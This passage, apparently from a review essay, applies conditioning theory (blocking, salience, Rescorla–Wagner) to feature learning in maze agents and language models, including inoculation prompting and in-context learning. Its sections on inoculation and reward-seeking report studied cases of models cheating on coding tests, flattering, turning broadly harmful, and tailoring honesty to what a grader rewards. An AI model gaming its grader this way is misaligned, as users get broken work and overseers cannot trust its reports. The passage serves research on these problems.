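| Summed strength of the cues present | Value of the goal object, $v$ |
| Salience, $\alpha_i$ | Diagonal entry $[SS^T]_{ii}$ |
| Total strength the outcome supports, $\lambda$ | $1/\tau$, about 1.43 |
| Learning rate, $\beta$ | $\tau\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, at most 0.17 |
| Absent cues do not change | Absent features change through the other entries of $SS^T$ |
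| No rule for turning strength into choices | Predicts how often the agent reaches each object |

If $S$ had entries only on its diagonal, the two rules would differ only in the learning rate, which affects how fast the agent learns but not the values it ends up with. The off-diagonal entries let training on one feature raise or lower the value of another that wasn't present. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles (the entry is 1.28), perhaps because the two look alike when drawn in 16 × 16 pixels. Training on crosses lowers the value of rings (−1.46).

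The last row of the table matters for forecasting, because an experimenter can check the model's output directly against a count of test mazes.

A less obvious difference is that $\lambda$ comes from the bonus for unpredictability, whereas in conditioning it depends on the size of the reward. Without that bonus, the error would shrink but never reach zero, just as it does under logistic loss, and a blocked feature would slowly catch up. The model's permanent blocking therefore depends on a term that Brown and Young added and fitted. They also acknowledge that salience and earlier preferences might matter less if agents trained for far longer, which the fitted equations can't represent. Each stage gets 100 simulated steps, however long the real training took, and that is enough for the examples below to run to completion.

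### A worked example

The fitted table $SS^T$ makes it possible to calculate what the model says about the opening maze. The entries for redness, cross and diamond are:

| | Redness | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness | 4.516 | −0.414 | 0.352 |
| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 | −0.792 |
| Diamond | 0.352 | −0.792 | 3.500 |

If every feature starts with a value of zero and the agent trains on red crosses, redness gains value in proportion to 4.516 − 0.414 = 4.102 and the cross shape in proportion to 8.882 − 0.414 = 8.468. Their values must add up to the target, so the cross shape ends with 8.468/12.570, or 67%, of the target and redness with 33%. After training on red diamonds, the same calculation gives redness 56% and the diamond shape 44%.

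In the second stage, the agent that trained on red diamonds trains on red crosses. As fractions of the target, its value for redness starts at 0.56 and its value for the cross shape at −0.14, because training on red diamonds slightly lowered the value of crosses. A red cross therefore starts at 0.42, which leaves 0.58 to learn. The cross shape gets 67% of that, which raises its value to 0.25. Without the first stage, it would have reached 0.67.

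| Training | Redness | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

The numbers match the patterns that Brown and Young saw in the agents. Redness is stronger after two red goals than after one. The cross is weak if the agent already followed red, but nearly unaffected (0.65) if the first goal was a blue diamond. The value of diamonds barely falls during training on red crosses. Plain Rescorla–Wagner produces most of these patterns. With only the diagonal entries as saliences, the cross would have reached 0.29 after red diamonds and 0.66 without them.

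The fit is worse for the agent trained only on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red. Each object also has a second feature, so a fair comparison averages over all red objects and over all diamonds. If the latent variables start at zero, red objects are worth 0.66 of the target on average and diamonds 0.60, a much smaller difference than the agent's behaviour suggests. With the fitted starting value of −0.372, which makes the simulated agent slightly averse to everything before training, the two averages are practically equal. Since only one agent had this training, the real agent's preference for red may have been partly luck.

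With the fitted starting value, an agent trained on red crosses and then offered a blue cross and a red diamond should reach the blue cross in about 56 of 100 mazes, the red diamond in about 12, and neither in about 32. Brown and Young included an agent with exactly that training when they fitted the numbers, so this is not strictly a forecast.

### How well the model predicted

Brown and Young measured the mismatch between the observed frequencies $\hat p$ and the predicted ones $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

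$$\sum_k \hat p_k\,\log\frac{\hat p_k}{q_k},$$

where $k$ runs over the two objects and "neither". A perfect prediction scores zero. They compared the full model with four altered versions and with a guess of one third for each outcome. One version ignored the order of the training stages and another considered only the last stage. A third had no off-diagonal entries in $S$. The fourth also lacked them but gave pairs of features, such as "red and cross", values of their own.

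| Version | Fitted to all agents | Held-out training sequences | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores order | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Values for pairs of features | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No cross-feature terms | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
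| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal guess | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The full model did about as well on held-out training sequences as on those used to fit it, so its 57 parameters did not overfit the data. It assigned about 20 in 100 mazes to the wrong outcome, compared with 37 for the equal guess. Elo scores computed from an agent's own choices misassigned about 9 in 100 in their held-out test. Across all agents and objects, the model's values explained 68% of the variation in the Elo scores.

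The model also picked the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs that weren't near-ties, but that figure somewhat overstates its accuracy. When Brown and Young left out the mazes in which the agent reached neither object and rescaled the other two frequencies, accuracy was 79.03%. Rescaling can't change which object the model predicts the agent will prefer, but it widens the observed gaps, so more pairs count as clear preferences. The added pairs include some in which the agent seldom reached either object, and the model is evidently worse at predicting those.

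Brown and Young also calculated the lowest loss any model of this kind could reach. It is 0.125, obtained by giving each agent its own best-fitting value for every feature. The full model gets about 89% of the way from the equal guess's loss to that limit, without using the agent's own choices in the held-out case. If each agent instead gets a separate value for every whole object, the loss falls to 0.092.

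The gap between those two limits bears on Pearce's configural theory, in which animals learn about whole patterns. If an object were worth exactly the sum of its colour and shape, separate values for whole objects would add nothing. Some of the improvement must come from having 24 free numbers per agent instead of ten, but some may come from agents learning about whole objects such as red crosses. The version with values for pairs of features tested this only loosely. It did better than the version with neither pairs nor cross-feature terms but worse than the full model, and nobody has reported a version with both pairs and cross-feature terms.

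### How much the result supports conditioning theory

The model's weak point is its saliences, which come from the same kind of choices that it then predicts. This invites the circularity objection. The objection is weaker here than it would be for a single experiment, because one table of saliences had to cover 298 agents and still worked on held-out ones. But the model needs other agents' choices to establish that crosses are salient, so it could not have predicted what the first agent would choose.

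It would be fairly easy to check independently whether the diagonal entries are learning rates. One group of agents could train on crosses whose colour changes in every maze, and another on red objects whose shape changes. The entries for the cross and for redness are 8.9 and 4.5, so if they are learning rates, the first group should learn its goal about twice as fast. The experimenter would have to separate this from the time it takes to learn to navigate, for instance by starting with agents that already can.

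Three of the ten diagonal entries were never tested as learning rates, because no agent trained on green, circles or hollow diamonds. The data constrain those entries only through how training on other features affected these three features. This is a reason for caution about Brown and Young's remark that the hollow diamond is the weakest shape.

The result for order was also disappointing, as ignoring order raised the loss by just 0.002. A lasting effect of history separates blocking from accounts that consider only the total set of training examples. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain a small part of the variation, and that their model may not yet describe them properly.

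The worked example suggests why the difference is so small. Suppose the agent trains on red diamonds and red crosses together until both reach the target value. Redness then ends at 0.67 and the two shapes at 0.33 each. The cross is much weaker than the 0.67 it would have had alone, even though neither goal was trained first, because redness is rewarded with both goals. A weak preference for crosses after training on two red goals is therefore not enough to demonstrate blocking.

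Brown and Young compared agents that trained on the same two goals in opposite orders, and this comparison does show an effect of history. When the goals shared a feature, agents were often much less attracted to crosses if the cross had come second. When the goals shared no feature, order made no strong difference. The model predicts both results (in the example with red goals, 0.25 for the cross if it comes second against 0.58 if it comes first). Each of the twelve possible training goals shares a feature with only five of the other eleven, so the effect is absent from more than half of the possible sequences, which dilutes it further in the average loss.

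The transfer test supports the order-sensitive model more strongly. This model and the version without order both learned their saliences only from agents with a single goal, so neither had any order effects to fit. When predicting two-stage agents, the order-sensitive model had a loss of 0.185, compared with 0.202 for the version without order. This is better evidence for the projection rule than the overall fit, because the rule had to predict the effects of a second stage without being fitted to any two-stage agents.

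The study mainly tests salience and history, and hardly tests predictive validity. In every training maze without a distractor, the goal's colour and shape were both perfectly reliable and fully redundant. Distractors can make one feature less informative than the other, and a model fitted without them predicted agents trained with them well (0.154). But no agent encountered a feature that led to reward only, say, 80% of the time, and the study included nothing like the relative validity experiment.

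It doesn't compare conditioning theory with simplicity bias either. All the alternatives are variants of the same model, and none ranks the features by description length or any other measure of simplicity. Supporters of the simplicity view could fairly say that "red" is the shortest rule that fits both red diamonds and red crosses, which also explains why redness came out so strong. The effect of order is harder for them to explain, because the number of functions that fit both goals is the same whichever goal came first. Brown and Young describe their findings as consistent with gradient starvation, which is closer to conditioning theory, but they didn't fit any version of it.

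Some of the error may also come from chance, because each sequence was run with only one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that changing the seed alone can turn a preference for colour into one for shape. Brown and Young reply that their many related sequences partly make up for this, since each colour and shape appears in many goals. That is enough to support averages, such as the high salience of crosses, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining error any model could have removed. If two agents with identical training would differ from each other as much as the predictions differ from the results, the model is already as good as a forecast from training can be. Repeating ten of the sequences with 20 seeds each would give a much better estimate of how much agents with identical training differ.

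Brown and Young also note that they used only one network design, one training algorithm, one type of maze and at most two stages. The ranking of features probably reflects that network design, though the method doesn't depend on it. They specifically suggest testing algorithms that learn the value of each action, such as deep Q-networks. They assume that colour and shape simply add up, and expect this assumption to fail where goals have more structure.

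### Later work

A follow-up research agenda, *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, treats the maze study as a proof of concept for predicting an AI system's motives from its training. It rests on four assumptions: that behaviour in new situations has structure, that a few interpretable variables capture this structure, that a description of training is enough to predict those variables, and that findings from some systems carry over to others trained differently. The agenda says that nobody has directly demonstrated the last two in language models. It proposes to try other networks, other algorithms and longer training sequences, and to look for cases where the simple model fails.

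Other recent work describes a mechanism that latent policy gradients lack. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, mention Brown and Young only in passing, but they analyse a closely related problem. They imagine an agent as a mixture of complete policies and let training change only the weights $w_i$ of the mixture. If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, the score that determines its weight grows at the rate

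$$w_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

A policy that the agent already uses more often therefore gets a larger update. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that policies earning less than the highest reward disappear and that, among equally good policies, any initial difference in how often the agent uses them keeps growing.

Suppose an agent initially heads for red things 20% of the time, heads for crosses 10% of the time and otherwise wanders without reward. The first two policies always reach the red cross, which is rewarded. By the time wandering has fallen to 1%, the agent heads for red things about fourteen times as often as for crosses, up from twice as often. In Brown and Young's model, by contrast, the same error updates all features, and nothing enlarges a small lead.

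The lead itself can come from chance. In simulations for Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post that Young co-wrote, two equally rewarded actions started out equally likely, and the agent tended to settle on whichever one it happened to sample more in the first few steps. Outcomes varied most across runs with small batches and large updates. Geodesic presents these as toy models that prove nothing about real systems, and calls for versions fitted to data.

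Training many agents on the same sequence with different random seeds would show which description fits maze agents better. If latent policy gradients are right, agents trained on red crosses should all end up with roughly the same mixture of preferences, about two parts cross to one part red. If one feature's lead over the other grows during training, most agents should follow a single feature almost exclusively, and which one should depend on the seed. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered a red or a green line showed some of each pattern, so both descriptions may be partly right.

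## Fine-tuned language models

The maze agents started from random weights, but a language model is first pretrained to predict the next word on a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a task with far fewer examples. The model already represents many of the features in those examples, so its pretraining should strongly affect which features it uses.

A model may represent a good feature and still not use it. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from an example of this. Other researchers had fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to predict whether one sentence implies another. The model predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Word overlap wasn't a perfect cue in training, since 10% of the overlapping pairs had a different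 label. Yet a probe could recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy.

### Extractability and evidence

Lovering and colleagues proposed that two measurements together predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. In their experiments, a target feature always gives the right label and a proxy usually accompanies it. An example can contain both features, neither, only the proxy or only the target, but the training data never include target-only examples. The first measurement, evidence, is the share of training examples that contain only the proxy, where relying on the proxy would give the wrong label.

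The other measurement is extractability, which they calculate from a minimum description length. Suppose someone has to send a list of labels, each recording whether a sentence contains a certain feature, to a person who already has the sentences. The sender divides the list into blocks and sends the first at a cost of one bit per label. Both people then train identical classifiers on that block and use them to predict the next one, so the sender only pays for what the classifier fails to predict. They retrain after every block. If the first block has $n_1$ labels, the total cost in bits is

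$$\text{MDL} = n_1 - \sum_{k\ge 2}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{block }k}\log_2 p_{k-1}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $p_{k-1}(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that a classifier trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct label. A label costs 1 bit if that probability is 0.5, 0.15 bits if it is 0.9 and 0.014 bits if it is 0.99. A feature that the classifier learns from a few examples therefore has a short description, and one that takes thousands of examples has a long one.

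Lovering and colleagues say this quantity measures the area under the loss curve, and therefore how fast the model learns. They let all the model's weights change while it learns each feature. In effect, they train a fresh copy of the model on each feature alone, as Kamin did with separate groups of rats. Training on each feature separately avoids the circularity that weakens many uses of salience.

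Extractability can't separate salience from simplicity, because it is both a learning speed and a description length. Marty and colleagues define simplicity bias by the same principle. If extractability predicts which cue wins, the result would fit both theories.

The first test used a small network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was the presence of a 2, and the target feature varied. When the target was the presence of a 1, which was about as easy to learn as the proxy, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contained the proxy without the target. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, which had a description about a thousand times longer than the proxy's, the network failed even when much of the training data contradicted the proxy.

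The main test used five models, including BERT and GPT-2, and 20 pairs of features in English sentences. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject and the proxy was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Lovering and colleagues raised the share of proxy-only examples in steps from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which a model performed almost perfectly. They then compared this share with the relative extractability of the target, the ratio

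$$\frac{\text{MDL}(\text{proxy})}{\text{MDL}(\text{target})}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to learn than the proxy. The higher the ratio, the less evidence the models needed to use the target. When the ratio was high enough, they used the target even if the two features always occurred together in training. The ratio was a good predictor of the evidence needed for BERT and a rather loose one for GPT-2. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for a simpler network with pretrained word vectors, and −0.50 for GPT-2.

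Conditioning theory predicts a trade-off of this kind. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, each proxy-only trial weakens the proxy, and the trials that follow with both features divide the resulting error between them. If a share $p$ of trials contain only the proxy, and the proxy and target have saliences $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_t$, the proxy's strength falls on each trial by a fraction of about

$$p\,\beta\,\frac{\alpha_s\,\alpha_t}{\alpha_s+\alpha_t}.$$

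In the earlier example, where one trial in a hundred separated redness from shape, this is 0.04% per trial. If shape were only a tenth as salient, $p$ would have to be about twelve times as large for shape to overtake redness in the same time. A model fine-tuned for a fixed number of steps should therefore need more evidence when the target is harder to learn.

The details fit less well. The fraction in that formula is always close to the smaller of the two saliences, so the slower feature mostly determines the rate, whichever one it is. But Lovering and colleagues found that in most cases the ratio explained the results better than the extractability of either feature alone. They acknowledge that they haven't shown extractability causes a model to use a feature, and suggest testing this by first training the model on another task that makes the target easier to extract.

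### Reinforcement learning on GPT-2

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same two measurements work when a model learns from reward. They used a version of GPT-2 already trained on film reviews. The model received the opening of a review and continued it. A separate sentiment classifier rewarded positive text if the opening contained the target feature and negative text otherwise.

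In one task, the opening began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a high rating, and the proxy was the word "review" after it. There were thus four kinds of prompt:

- both features (a high rating followed by "review");
- neither (a low rating alone);
- proxy only (a low rating followed by "review");
- target only (a high rating alone), which appeared only in tests.

Cruz and colleagues measured each feature's description length before reinforcement learning, using five random seeds. For each of six tasks, the table gives the ratio and the smallest tested share of proxy-only prompts at which the model earned a high reward on those prompts.

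| Target feature | Proxy | Ratio | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign, placed second | Hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign | 1.58 | none |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

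The first and last rows contain the same two features with their roles reversed, so the features themselves can't explain the difference between the rows. The Rescorla–Wagner model also predicts where the change occurs. When the features always appear together, the more salient one ends with more than half the strength, so the language model should need evidence only when the ratio is below 1. The results on all six tasks fit this prediction. Cruz and colleagues measured extractability with ordinary labelled examples, and Garcia and Koelling found in rats that a cue's salience can change with the outcome. Here, however, the measurement carried over from labels to rewards.

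On target-only prompts, more evidence against the proxy raised the reward in the rating task, as expected. It didn't in most of the other tasks, although the model had stopped treating the proxy alone as a reason to write positive text. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to handle the three kinds of training prompt separately and couldn't generalize to target-only prompts. For example, the rule "write positive text if both features are present" earns full reward in training but fails when only the target is present.

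That is a problem for any theory that adds up a separate strength for each feature. Given enough evidence against the proxy, the Rescorla–Wagner model assigns all the strength to the target, so the target should work perfectly well alone. Pearce's configural theory, in which animals learn about whole patterns, explains the failures more easily. A model that is correctly predicted to stop following the proxy may therefore still fail to follow the target.

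In the task with the hardest target, an even number of spaces, the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply when half of the training prompts contained only the proxy. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Only a quarter of the training prompts called for positive text, so always writing negative text was correct for the other three quarters. The high reward on proxy-only prompts in the first row of the table may therefore reflect this behavior rather than any use of the target.

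Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, because training hadn't produced a good policy. This is defensible, since a model's choice of feature means little unless the model is competent. But if training failed more often when the target was hard to extract, the exclusions would have removed more runs from those tasks, and the remaining runs might not be typical.

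GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. The results were similar for a larger version and for a second set of tasks, which involved toxic text. Cruz and colleagues used the smaller model's description lengths for the larger version. The experiments didn't cover models that reason at length before they answer, or training in which dozens of features compete.

Features that were hard for GPT-2 may be easy for a model with more pretraining. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this by pretraining versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, then fine-tuning each on sentences in which a grammatical feature and a superficial one were fully redundant. For example, the main verb ended in "-ing" whenever "the" came before "a". Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical feature when it was the only one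 available, but they strongly preferred the superficial one. Only the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, preferred grammatical features with some regularity. With more pretraining, models also generally needed fewer separating examples to change their preference, in tests where these examples made up 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the fine-tuning data.

Whether a model can represent a feature is thus a poor guide to whether it will use that feature. Salience in a language model is also partly learned. Mackintosh's theory can accommodate this, because it holds that attention to a cue grows when the cue has been a good predictor, and grammar is useful for predicting text. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that extractability is hard to apply to learning within a prompt.

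### Inoculation prompting

Two papers from October 2025 describe inoculation prompting, a technique that looks much like blocking. A developer can use it when the training examples contain two traits and the model should learn only one. In the training prompts, the developer tells the model to show the unwanted trait, then removes that instruction when the model is in use.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way normally adopts both habits. When every training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and in lower case.

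The instruction corresponds to the noise in Kamin's experiment, the rest of the conversation to the light, and Spanish to the shock. Earlier training has already made the instruction a good predictor of Spanish, so the model has little error left from which to learn to speak Spanish in general. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole.

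Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put a similar idea into an equation. Let $T^*$ be the level of a trait in the training data and $T_{\text{prompt}}$ the level that the instruction already produces before training. The change in the trait when the instruction is absent is then

$$T_{\text{after}}-T_{\text{before}} = k\,\big(T^*-T_{\text{prompt}}\big),$$

where $k$ is the share of the learning that carries over to prompts without the instruction. The bracket has the same form as the prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner model. If all the examples are in Spanish and the instruction already produces Spanish 90% of the time, a $k$ of 1 implies that the model will speak Spanish 10 percentage points more often without the instruction. With no instruction in training, the rise would be 100 points.

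Wichers and colleagues don't mention conditioning, and neither do Tan and colleagues in their main text, so the comparison with blocking needs separate support. A good test is whether the instruction works because of what the model had already learned about it. Any text that appears in every training example and is absent later could weaken a trait through overshadowing, or simply because the prompt has changed. Tan and colleagues tested different texts on a model that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. Instructions that described the harmful trait or the faulty code greatly reduced the effect. A meaningless string of symbols didn't, and neither did an instruction with nearly the same wording that left out the faults.

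Tan and colleagues also created the earlier learning themselves. They first trained a smaller model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of the two names in every prompt. "You are Bob" was about as effective as a direct instruction at protecting the model against learning to answer in Spanish, and it had no such effect without the first stage. This is very close to Kamin's procedure. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, which the theory doesn't explain unless the model had learned that association less well.

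Wichers and colleagues tested the technique on a proxy. They fine-tuned a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored lower. The test data reversed this relationship. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the proxy. Telling it the same about food or shoe size worked much worse.

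If the equation is right, instructions that produce more of the unwanted trait before training should protect better against it. Across the instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried, the correlation between trait production before training and protection was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 for both flattery and code that cheats on tests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to produce harmful behaviour in the untrained model, possibly because the model refused. The best of ten rewordings, which asked the model to play a villain, produced more harmful behaviour.

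The equation also predicts a negative change when the instruction produces more of a trait than the training data contain. Wichers and colleagues saw a case of this, which resembles overexpectation. The result is consistent with both squared error and logistic loss, because the data showed the trait at an intermediate level and either loss would push the model down towards that level.

Other results are harder to reconcile with a prediction error. None of the instructions made one model, Qwen 2, cheat on coding tests before fine-tuning, so by the equation they should have given no protection. But they reduced cheating far more than unrelated instructions did. Perhaps they made cheating code somewhat more probable without changing the model's answers, which would be enough to lower the training signal. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced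 flattery, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective.

Asking for an unwanted trait during training can also keep a model from learning a trait the developer wants. In a toy experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on empathetic and playful answers while instructing it to be playful, and it learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction already accounted for some of both traits.

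The blocking may not last, since Wichers and colleagues report preliminary signs in two settings that inoculation works less well with longer training. This would fit logistic loss better than the Rescorla–Wagner rule, because under logistic loss a blocked cue slowly catches up. Wichers and colleagues instead attribute it to training overriding the model's understanding of the instruction. Inoculation also doesn't erase the trait, which Tan and colleagues could still bring out fairly easily with other prompts.

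Both papers used only supervised fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues cite work by Azarbal's team that found that a related method works in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model can also learn to pursue something more general than a single trait.

### Reward-seeking and varied training

A grader is whatever scores a model's answers in reinforcement learning, such as a set of tests or another model. In training, the grader usually rewards what the user wants, so the model could learn to follow either. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader is called reward-seeking. If users want working code and the grader only runs three tests, such a model may write code that passes those tests but doesn't work otherwise.

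Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two cues by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, which implied that graders reward one style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. They didn't just state the preferences in a prompt, because models can be suspicious of such claims. The measure is

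$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses style $f$, $G$ gives the grader's preference and $D$ the other party's. If a model uses the style in 80% of answers when the grader likes it and in 30% when the other party does, the gap is 50 points. The comparison matters because documents about a style might lead a model to use it more often whoever was said to like it.

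Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. It stayed small when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient. The late version was also much more likely than the early one to let its honesty depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

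The trend may not be general. vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Its training differed from that of the model in the original study, and neither study varied the training to find out what produces reward-seeking.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely when a model trains on a wider range of tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced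 in both chess puzzles and coding tasks, while a trick that works only in chess puzzles gets no reinforcement from coding tasks.

It is tempting to call this relative validity, the effect in which animals respond less to a light when the tones that accompany it are better predictors. But varied training can favour the general strategy even if every local trick is perfectly reliable where it applies. Suppose there are $E$ environments, each with its own local cue of salience $\alpha_l$, and one general cue of salience $\alpha_g$ that is present in all of them. All the cues start at zero and every trial ends in a reward of 1. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the general cue gains strength in every environment and ends at

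$$V_g=\frac{E\,\alpha_g}{E\,\alpha_g+\alpha_l}.$$

Variety thus multiplies the general cue's salience by the number of environments. If $\alpha_l$ is 0.4 and $\alpha_g$ is only 0.01, the general cue ends with 2% of the strength with one environment, 50% with 40 and 91% with 400. Every cue always predicts the outcome correctly in this example, so the effect comes from how often each cue appears, as in the theorem on gradient starvation by Tachet des Combes and colleagues.

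Relative validity adds to this when a model tries a trick from one coding task in another where it fails, because the trick then predicts reward less reliably across training as a whole. Working out what the grader rewards remains reliable, as long as the model can do it correctly.

Simplicity also favours the general strategy, because one long rule can be shorter than many short ones combined. If each environment needs its own local trick that takes 5 bits to describe, and the general strategy takes 30 bits, the general strategy is shorter once there are more than six environments.

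Both theories predict that variety favours reward-seeking, so confirming this would not support one over the other. They differ on how much variety is needed. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a general cue that is ten times less salient needs ten times as many environments to reach the same strength. Under the description-length account, a strategy that is ten times less probable at the start is only about 3.3 bits longer, so a seventh environment would make up for it. In *Physics of RL*, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when the starting probability and the variety are both on logarithmic scales. That shape is closer to the conditioning account, but it comes from a toy model, not trained networks.

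An experimenter could test this on real models by taking several versions of a model that differ in how readily they reason about the grader, and training each on 10, 100 or 1,000 kinds of task with the same total compute. The experimenter would need to measure the starting versions carefully. Geodesic focuses on this stage, studying the properties that a model brings from pretraining and early fine-tuning into heavy reinforcement learning. To separate relative validity from frequency, the experimenter could run the training twice, once with tasks where every local trick always works and once with tasks where tricks from one task sometimes fail in another.

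## Learning within a prompt

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a language model can also form associations from its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists invented words with labels, for example, the model can often label the next word correctly, but it loses the association when the prompt is removed. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) repeated a pair of tokens (words or word fragments) many times in a prompt and then showed the first token alone. Six open models learned to predict the second token with 90% to 100% accuracy. Two later got worse, one after only 40 repetitions. This decline doesn't fit the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which an association doesn't weaken while the outcome keeps arriving as predicted.

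### Two timescales

A model learns from a prompt through a computation that its fixed weights carry out, not through gradient descent. Different training can produce different computations, so cues in a prompt may not compete the same way as cues in training.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared the two timescales on the same problem. Every item had two features. Items AX and AW had one label, BW had another, and the test item was BX. The first feature (A or B) predicts the label perfectly, so a learner that follows it gives BX the label of BW. A learner that compares whole items should be undecided, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

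Small transformers that had learned the items through training always followed the first feature. Small transformers that met the items only in the prompt were undecided. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the first result. If the label of BW counts as 1 and the other label as 0, then once no error remains,

$$V_B+V_X=(V_B+V_W)+(V_A+V_X)-(V_A+V_W)=1+0-0=1.$$

When each item appears equally often, a rule that only counts how often features and labels occurred together predicts the second result, and so does Pearce's configural theory.

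Behaviour within a prompt also depended on earlier training. When Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts that required following one feature, the models also followed one feature when the items were new. In a test with colour and shape words as the features, a language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the predictive feature, while one with a billion hardly did. When neither feature was the better predictor, the large model preferred colour.

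More recent comparisons also find differences between learning from a prompt and learning through fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models invented languages by both methods. The methods produced similar preferences among strings when a model had partly learned a language, but the preferences diverged as it learned more. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models could generalize more flexibly from information in a prompt than from the same information in fine-tuning.

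A prompt can also conflict with what a model learned in training. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, gave models examples in which one label always went with short texts and the other with long ones. Models generally began to use length as a cue after about eight examples. When fine-tuning had already taught a model to use length, 16 examples with the opposite pattern could counteract that bias, an effect that a forecast based only on training would miss.

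### The DeltaNet rule

Attention is the part of a language model that retrieves information from earlier in the text. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens to find which values to retrieve. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) compares several kinds of attention with theories of animal learning.

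Linear attention keeps one table of numbers, $S$, and updates it after every token. With the key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ written as rows, the plain version is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t.$$

DeltaNet, a variant named after the delta rule (another name for the Widrow–Hoff rule), uses

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t^{\top}\big(v_t - k_t S_{t-1}\big).$$

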